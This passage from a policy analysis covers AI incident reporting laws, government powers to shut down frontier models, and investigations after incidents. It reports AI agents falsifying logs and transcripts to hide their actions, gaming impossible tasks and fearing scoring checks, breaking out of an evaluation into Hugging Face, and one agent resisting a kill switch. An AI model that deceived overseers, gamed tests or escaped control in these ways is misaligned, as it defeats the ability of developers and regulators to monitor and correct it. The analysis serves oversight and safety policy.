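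Ten members of Congress would receive these notices: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and six committee chairs, who come from the majority party. The senior minority members of those committees are not on the list, so they would depend on their party leaders or the chairs for the information.

### What the report has to contain

California's form will be short. According to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, a report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items. Cedar would give March 1 as the date and deception of the developer as the reason the incident qualifies, state that the model falsified logs to conceal prohibited downloads, and report that the incident was associated with internal use.

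A short deadline is reasonable for a short form because a company can describe an incident in two sentences before fully understanding it. But the form leaves out the date of discovery. In the Medicare case, a report in this format would have shown June 18 but not August 12, the date of discovery, so an official couldn't have told whether OpenAI reported on time. The form also has no line for who else might be affected or whether the danger has passed. A developer could include this information in its plain statement but isn't required to.

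The FRONTIER Act would require similar information and let the Under Secretary add to it by regulation. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further and would require developers to report, as far as they know, the date or period of discovery, any suspected attacker, the route of attack, the safeguard that failed, and the implications for national security or public safety.

To make this workable, Rep. Moran's bill would allow an incomplete first report but require developers to file supplements as they learned more, including about the steps they were taking to reduce the risk. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A company could send the four items on time, finish its internal investigation a month later, and keep the findings to itself. The RAISE Act lets New York's office close this gap by writing rules that require more information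 after an incident.

The EU code has the most complete schedule. After the first report, a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

There are two good arguments for keeping the first report brief. Early facts are often wrong, which is the usual objection to fast reports. Services Australia initially rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, and a week later its staff were still checking logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. A 72-hour report may also take time from the engineers trying to contain the problem. These are weaker arguments for waiting 15 days, because officials can't act on a report they don't have, and they can treat an early one as provisional.

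False alarms do harm, however, particularly if the recipient acts on them or they leak. Lawmakers could encourage early reports by promising not to penalize a good-faith first account that turned out to be wrong, provided the developer corrected it promptly. Moran's bill comes close, since it directs Commerce to design the rules so that companies can report before they have all the facts.

### Who may read it

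SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and New York's law has the same exemption. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from federal disclosure law and override state and local laws that might otherwise require their release. The FRONTIER Act would give access only to officials with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies.

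It makes sense to keep an incident report secret until the flaw is fixed. Attackers could use a report on stolen weights or a new way past a model's filters as instructions, and developers would leave out useful details if they expected competitors to read the report. Both reasons weaken over time, and once the developer has fixed the flaw, other companies and outside researchers have more to gain from the details than attackers do, unless the same weakness exists elsewhere.

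Governments can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. In the week after Services Australia confirmed the breach, its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Ministerial staff worried that the company might disclose the breach first. The portal was already offline by then, so there was less need for secrecy to protect it.

The public will get most of its information from yearly summaries. Starting January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must produce one based on anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's summaries begin a year later and may include recommended changes to the law. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report to Congress and the president by January 1, 2028.

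These summaries will be hard to make both anonymous and useful because there are so few frontier developers. If the office writes that one company's model deceived its engineers by falsifying download logs, people in the industry may guess which company it was. To prevent this, the office might write only that developers reported four incidents. A count that small would be of little use even for tracking the trend, because if the true rate stayed at four a year, chance alone would produce seven or more incidents in about one year in nine.

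The summaries will also come late. Cedar's March 2027 incident would first appear in California's January 2028 report, ten months later, and by then other developers might have had the same problem with their own models. The office could instead send developers a short technical warning as soon as it understood the failure, describing how the model hid its downloads without naming Cedar. SB 53 doesn't require such a warning, and it doesn't include other developers among the permitted recipients of the reports themselves.

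Developers also worry that governments and plaintiffs will use a report against them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar a report from evidence in any civil or criminal case against the company that filed it. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The company could still be held liable for the incident based on evidence from other sources.

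This protection should produce franker reports, but it could deprive victims of the best evidence of what engineers knew. The ban on using reports "to regulate" is also very broad. If a report showed that a company's monitoring didn't work, a state official could be unable to cite it as a reason for requiring better monitoring. A narrower rule might protect only the first report, which the company has had little time to check, and leave later supplements unprotected.

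Australia has not decided whether to limit how officials can use incident reports. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement didn't mention such limits, although the review of the Medicare breach had recommended exploring protections for those who report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the review also suggested considering a new crime of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct. If both ideas become law, the drafters will need to say whether a prosecutor may use a company's own report to prove the crime.

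## Who may order a model restricted or shut down

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models worldwide. Congress had passed no law about shutting down AI models, so the department relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. This was the first known use of those rules against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Several federal proposals would create a dedicated emergency power instead.

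### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and required Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

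Commerce did not give details of its security concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's filters.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents two very different accounts of the danger. One is from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

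According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company later tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a government laboratory could check it by repeating the test. The government's side was much harder to check because officials had published neither the order nor the reasons for it, as Just Security pointed out at the time.

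Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" notice, a private message telling a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such notices to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal authority a poor fit for the order. One regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

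It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

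The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy much of the model by asking it a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner the running version as this kind of export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework at least plausible on its face. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something that export law covers. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access.

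The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

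An order based on nationality was a poor response to a faulty filter. If Fable 5 had been a usable cyber weapon, an American criminal could have misused it as easily as a foreign one, yet the directive would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. The order became a complete shutdown only because the company couldn't sort its customers by nationality. It also locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the filter.

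### The proposed powers side by side

Two House bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary order a model restricted or shut down. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, so it has no clauses to compare.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of CISA, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Under Secretary |
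| Necessary finding | None published | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first |
| Steps short of a shutdown | A license requirement for foreign nationals | Any proportionate action, such as suspending particular accounts | Limits on particular users, purposes or channels, or a condition that safeguards be in place |
| Duration | 18 days, until Commerce lifted it | No expiry date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
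| Challenge | An outside company sued | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at Commerce; federal court after a final order |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government 90 days from enactment to write rules on the shutdown ability that companies must keep. A company would need to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend one account or pattern of use, or shut the whole system down.

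Officials writing these rules would have to consider a graduated approach for when there is a credible risk but no incident yet. A company might slow the model, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. These measures are sensible, but the bill only requires officials to consider them, so the final rules might leave them out.

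The emergency power would become available later than the graduated measures. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred," such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command or hiding its actions from a monitor. If officials learned that a model on sale could help someone build a weapon, they could not issue an order until a covered incident occurred. The bill would not have authorized the June directive on either side's account of the facts, because people had bypassed Fable 5's filters and the model had not resisted or concealed anything.

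The bill also gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident. An emergency order could therefore come more than two weeks after the emergency began, unless officials heard about it some other way.

The bill may not cover an unreleased model that a company uses internally, because it applies to companies based on the technology they offer to outsiders. One of the models that escaped in July was a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use.

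After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did. It would also have to tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence and makes it possible to restart the model later, but it also means the weights could still be stolen.

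An order under this bill would have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied, and the company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A mistaken order could stay in force until the court took up the case, so the bill would be better if it gave orders an expiry date.

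### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a much more detailed procedure. If the Secretary of Commerce became worried about the model built by Cedar, the invented retailer, the Secretary would normally have to notify Cedar first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger were too immediate for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order at once but would have to explain the lack of notice in writing.

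Cedar would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. Commerce would have to show Cedar all the information it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. If the Secretary never ruled, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days and no final order could follow. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, delay would disadvantage the company.

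A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can issue it only while the provisional order is in force, so the two together last at most 135 days before the government needs a new finding. If Cedar requested its hearing on the day the provisional order arrived, the ruling would be due by day 30 and the provisional order would lapse by day 37, reducing the maximum to 127 days. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

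Every order would have to describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary could also make a restriction apply only while a safeguard is missing. In June, for example, Commerce could have barred Fable 5 only until Anthropic had a filter that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic would have known what it had to do, and customers would have had some idea of how long they might wait.

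The required finding of an imminent catastrophic risk could be made even if the disaster is years away. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, which can exist today even if the disaster is not near. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress could prevent the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be near.

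It is unclear whether the June facts would have met this test. One part of the definition covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available," and Anthropic could argue that weaker models already provided the same help. Another part excludes information that people can find in sources other than foundation models, so Commerce could argue that a competitor's model doesn't count.

Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment if the department "has published methods bearing on the finding." This gives a Secretary who wants to avoid the assessment an incentive not to publish any methods. Congress could require the department to publish its methods by a set date.

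#### Access to the courts

No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Only the federal district court in Washington could review the final order, and it would have to set a schedule within 10 days. It could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

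The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If Commerce had used a provisional order and withdrawn it after 18 days, no court could have considered whether the evidence justified it. A government might use such an order to get concessions from a company. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts, but even a single 45-day order could seriously damage a company during a product launch.

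The public might not officially hear about a provisional order either. The Secretary would have to send it to several congressional committees within three days but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. The rule looks like a direct response to the events of June, but an official could avoid it by giving a different reason for the restriction. Commerce's letter relied on export law and gave no details of the danger, so the department could have argued that section 8 didn't apply. The rule would be stronger if it also required officials to state their reasons whenever they restricted a frontier model under another law.

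### Whether a judge should decide first

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model, even after deciding that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The danger would have to involve mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could stop a model. Baker Botts describes the text as an early, private draft.

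The draft is consistent with what Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive, when it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided it was part of a transparent and fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts." The draft would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it had just received, so lawmakers have reason to read it as a defense of the company's interests as well as a safety proposal.

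Charlie Bullock gives the draft qualified praise but considers it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The criticism fits the emergency power, since Commerce could issue an order under the FRONTIER Act on its own authority. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* reports that Anthropic has also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in the Senate negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. This is a secondhand account of anonymous reporting, so it deserves some caution.

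Federal judges can act quickly, issuing temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is strong. To persuade a judge, Commerce would also have had to describe its concern about Fable 5. But few judges have any experience with frontier models, and an unsure judge might ask for more evidence while a dangerous model kept running. The judge would also hear the government's evidence before anyone had had much time to test that evidence.

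A compromise would let Commerce act immediately but make its order expire after perhaps seven days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to produce the Amazon report in court by June 19. The compromise would keep most of the speed of the FRONTIER Act and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

### Political misuse and honest mistakes

The June directive came during a larger dispute. The Defense Department had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes," and the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told agencies to cut their ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* recounts this history and reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's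 action, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions.

Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. Neither point proves that the directive was retaliation. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw, and the government had a good reason to act. But outsiders can't tell whether an order was issued in good faith or as retaliation if the government doesn't publish its reasons.

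The decision also involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Neither House bill would require the deciding Secretary to get anyone else's agreement. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints, but expressly allows the Secretary to overrule that official. Requiring a second signature from another department would make misuse harder, and getting it need not take more than a few hours.

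Simple arithmetic supports giving officials a strong power, because they could be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. Cedar's model was assumed to bring its users $2 billion in benefits a year, so a 45-day shutdown would cost them about $247 million. If the feared attack would do $200 billion in harm, the shutdown is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than about 1 in 800. For the full 135 days, the threshold is about 1 in 270.

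Shutting down a model only works if it makes an attack less likely. Withdrawing one model achieves very little if attackers can get the same help from another that stays on sale, as Anthropic's tests in June suggested they can. Officials should therefore have to compare a model with its competitors before they order it off the market, or at least before they renew the order.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating bypasses. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies shouldn't write such a scale alone, since they would benefit from a lenient one. But even a rough common scale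 would have given both sides something more definite to argue about.

### Services that depend on the model

Anthropic described the June directive as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Companies had also built the models into programming tools, sales platforms and other software. Greenberg Traurig warned that the effects might be especially important where an integration automatically adopts the newest model. A business with such an integration could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its release without choosing it.

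The firm advised clients to find every direct and indirect connection to the models, including aliases and automatic routing, and to disable or redirect each one. Redirecting can be difficult because a company that has checked a medical or financial tool with one model may have to check it again with another, and contracts may restrict where customers' data can go.

An emergency order could endanger lives if a hospital or a power company relied on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but neither bill expressly requires the Secretary to weigh that risk when issuing an order. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also doesn't require anyone to warn customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns about business continuity.

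Narrower orders would reduce the damage. The Secretary could stop new customers from signing up, disable a model's ability to run code, or exempt a list of essential services. Anthropic's own repair worked on individual requests. When the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, it goes to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and the user's other work continues.

Essential services would still need a fallback. An earlier version from the same developer is the easiest replacement, but it may share the fault that led to the order. A competitor's model is less likely to have that fault but will take longer to connect and test. For some jobs, the only safe fallback may be a procedure that people can carry out without AI.

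### What an order cannot reach

A shutdown order works best against a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Every agent that uses the model has to send requests to those computers, so the developer can stop all the agents by refusing their requests. But malicious software that an agent has already installed on someone else's machine may keep running without the model.

An order to restrict or shut down a model is much less effective once outsiders have the weights. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, one contributor argues that a kill switch assumes a central point of control that doesn't exist, because people copy, modify and distribute model weights. This is true of openly released and stolen models, but a large share of frontier use still goes through the developers' own services.

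An order under the FRONTIER Act would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier would not be acting together with the developer, and officials might not know who or where that person was.

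The AI Kill Switch Act is even narrower, because it covers only companies with large revenues that offer outsiders access to a model. For openly released models, the government can intervene effectively only before the release. After that, it can only help potential victims defend themselves.

American orders are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. Commerce could take Fable 5 away from users in every country because Anthropic is an American company that complied. It has much less power over Kimi K2.7, whose developer is in China. Shutting down an American model could push foreign customers toward models like Kimi, which would leave US officials with less influence over the models people use.

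Finally, a company may receive a valid order and be unable to comply. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. That scenario comes from science fiction, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* reports a milder real case, in which an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually.

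Legal authority is also useless until someone notices the problem. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) supports the bill partly by citing OpenAI models that roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An order could have shortened that period only if someone had known about the models. The example therefore supports monitoring at least as much as it supports a shutdown power.

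Regular drills would show whether a shutdown works. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, about the number in the Hugging Face incident, has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ignoring a stop command. The chance that at least one keeps running is about 70 percent. An engineer who tested the command on ten agents would almost certainly see it work every time.

A useful drill would stop a large group of agents at once, in an isolated environment, and measure how long the last one took to stop. It would also disconnect the model from a few essential services to see whether their fallbacks worked. Tom's Hardware reports that leading laboratories are already running scenarios for a runaway AI, but neither House bill expressly requires a company to rehearse. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering a real one. Officials could add drills to the yearly rules under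 that bill and require companies to report any agent that didn't stop.

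## Investigating an incident and testing again

OpenAI had repaired a related fault in the week before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken administrator control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company took the service offline on July 5, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

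Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on July 6, just after the repair. Even if they were independent, three failures are compatible with a true success rate above 60 percent. A few days of deliberate attacks on the repaired service might have exposed the second flaw before the evaluations restarted.

An incident report improves safety only if someone then preserves the evidence, finds the cause, chooses a correction, checks that it works and warns other developers. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on US rules for aviation and nuclear power to propose a regime in which developers strengthen their security and safety procedures in the final phase. The requirements in most AI laws and bills end well before that phase.

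### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need the model's weights, its instructions, the tools it could use and complete logs of what it did. A developer can change or delete all of these within minutes, often for good reasons. After the July break-ins, OpenAI wiped compromised machines and reinstalled their software. This removes an intruder's footholds but destroys evidence unless someone copies the machines' contents first.

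Agents may tamper with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. Agents could also have altered the messages on their message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it a day before OpenAI copied it on July 20. The investigators think this unlikely but could not rule it out.

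Lawmakers could require developers to write logs directly to a separate system that the model cannot reach. They should also require developers to keep preserved models usable for tests. OpenAI encrypted the research model that had carried out most of the attack and restricted access to it, so the outside investigators could not run it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Containing the model was sensible, but the investigators could not check whether it would do the same thing under slightly different conditions. An isolated copy would have kept the model contained while still allowing those tests.

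### The Hugging Face inquiries

OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of AI systems. They reached an agreement on July 29, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. They published their joint report four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's.

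The original plan gave the three outside researchers two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about 1,300 in all. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have based their findings on less than a quarter of these transcripts. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

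METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before the agreement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes it. METR wanted considerably broader access than the investigators got.

| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents |
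| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to find the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. The reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught any. A future inquiry should at least repeat part of the analysis with a second developer's model.

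METR took no payment from OpenAI, although the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information except the high-level terms of the work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they described. They also acknowledged that they had made some judgment calls in drafting partly out of worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued in a comment that Congress should consider requiring such investigations for incidents above a set severity.

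#### Where the accounts differ

Both reports attribute the attack mainly to the internal research model. Both also describe agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake and used a shared message board to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly because they feared that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI had not built such a check.

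This difference affects which correction to choose. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could hide them better. If they already had the answers, removing impossible tasks and training models to report when a task can't be done would help more.

Only OpenAI's report covers the company's mistakes in the weeks before the attack. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other missed signals. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but its response was outside the scope of the outside reviewers' work, so neither report contains independent confirmation that the list is complete.

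#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has tightened the isolation of its research computers and expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although a known incident is easier to detect than a new one.

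OpenAI also used the incident to build an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it. The rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is good evidence about ChatGPT but much weaker evidence about research systems, where the incident happened, because the agents there ran without those protections. OpenAI would need to run the same evaluation in its repaired research environment to know whether the correction works there.

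### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It determines the probable cause, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule, and recommends changes. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation it receives, but may refuse it. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though companies still have reasons to be defensive.

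The NTSB's independence would suit AI investigations, as would its practice of having the manufacturer's engineers assist under its direction. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled its data, and government investigators would need the same help. Unlike METR and Redwood, an NTSB team can subpoena records and take custody of wreckage. An AI investigator would need equivalent powers over weights and logs, including the power to order a developer to preserve them before investigators arrive.

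The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation. In that time, an AI developer may replace a model several times. METR thinks a full investigation of a model's behavior could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. An AI board could publish preliminary findings within 30 days, as the NTSB commonly does, and keep investigating the cause.

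A permanent board could have enough work even with only a few frontier developers. METR's survey of May 2026, which used information from four companies, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A small board could investigate the worst few each year and spend the rest of its time checking whether developers had acted on earlier recommendations.

#### Confidential reports of near misses

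Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident. This protection gives people a reason to report events that nobody else would have noticed.

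AI engineers also see near misses that never reach a regulator, so a confidential channel would be useful. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than it is for NASA, which can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, because a description of an unreleased model may identify both the company and the team. The immunity would also have to differ, because an engineer at a frontier developer has no federal license to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a trade secrets lawsuit. Protection from the employer would therefore encourage more reports than protection from the regulator.

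#### Compulsory reports about devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The usual deadline for these reports is 30 days. Manufacturers must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. AI laws could adopt this duty to investigate, since the developer has the best access to the evidence.

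Requiring reports doesn't guarantee that regulators receive them. In 1986, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported to it. Manufacturers had to report problems at the time, but hospitals did not. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990. The figure is old, but it supports requiring reports from organizations that use frontier models as well as from developers.

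A company that uses a model over the internet cannot preserve it for an investigator, as a hospital can by setting aside a faulty pump. The company has only its own requests and the model's answers, and the developer may update the model the same night. Developers should therefore attach an exact version number to every answer and keep each version for a set period, perhaps a year. Officials could then look for under-reporting by comparing customers' complaints with the developer's reports on the same version.

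### Which laws provide for an investigation

| Text | Investigation after an incident |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | None required; the Office of Emergency Services reviews the report |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | None required; New York's AI office reviews the report and can write rules requiring more information |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a general-purpose model itself |
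| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | The Under Secretary reviews the report and can order a new assessment from a very large developer |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill, June 2026) | The developer sends supplements; the sponsor's summary mentions no investigation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July 2026) | The Secretary of Homeland Security can investigate and issue subpoenas |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (House bill, 2026) | A board determines the causes of major cyber incidents |

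The yearly summaries from California's emergency office will cover incidents it has "reviewed," according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An official can review a one-page report without seeing any logs. The attorney general can investigate whether a company broke the law, but that may not reveal why the model misbehaved.

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would grant the strongest investigative powers of the US texts on frontier models. Officials could require testimony under oath and, where other law allows, investigate abroad. However, the bill's express duty to preserve evidence begins only with an emergency order, so a developer could lose or overwrite logs during the 15 days it has to report an incident. Congress could fix this by starting the duty when the developer discovers the incident.

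#### The House caucus

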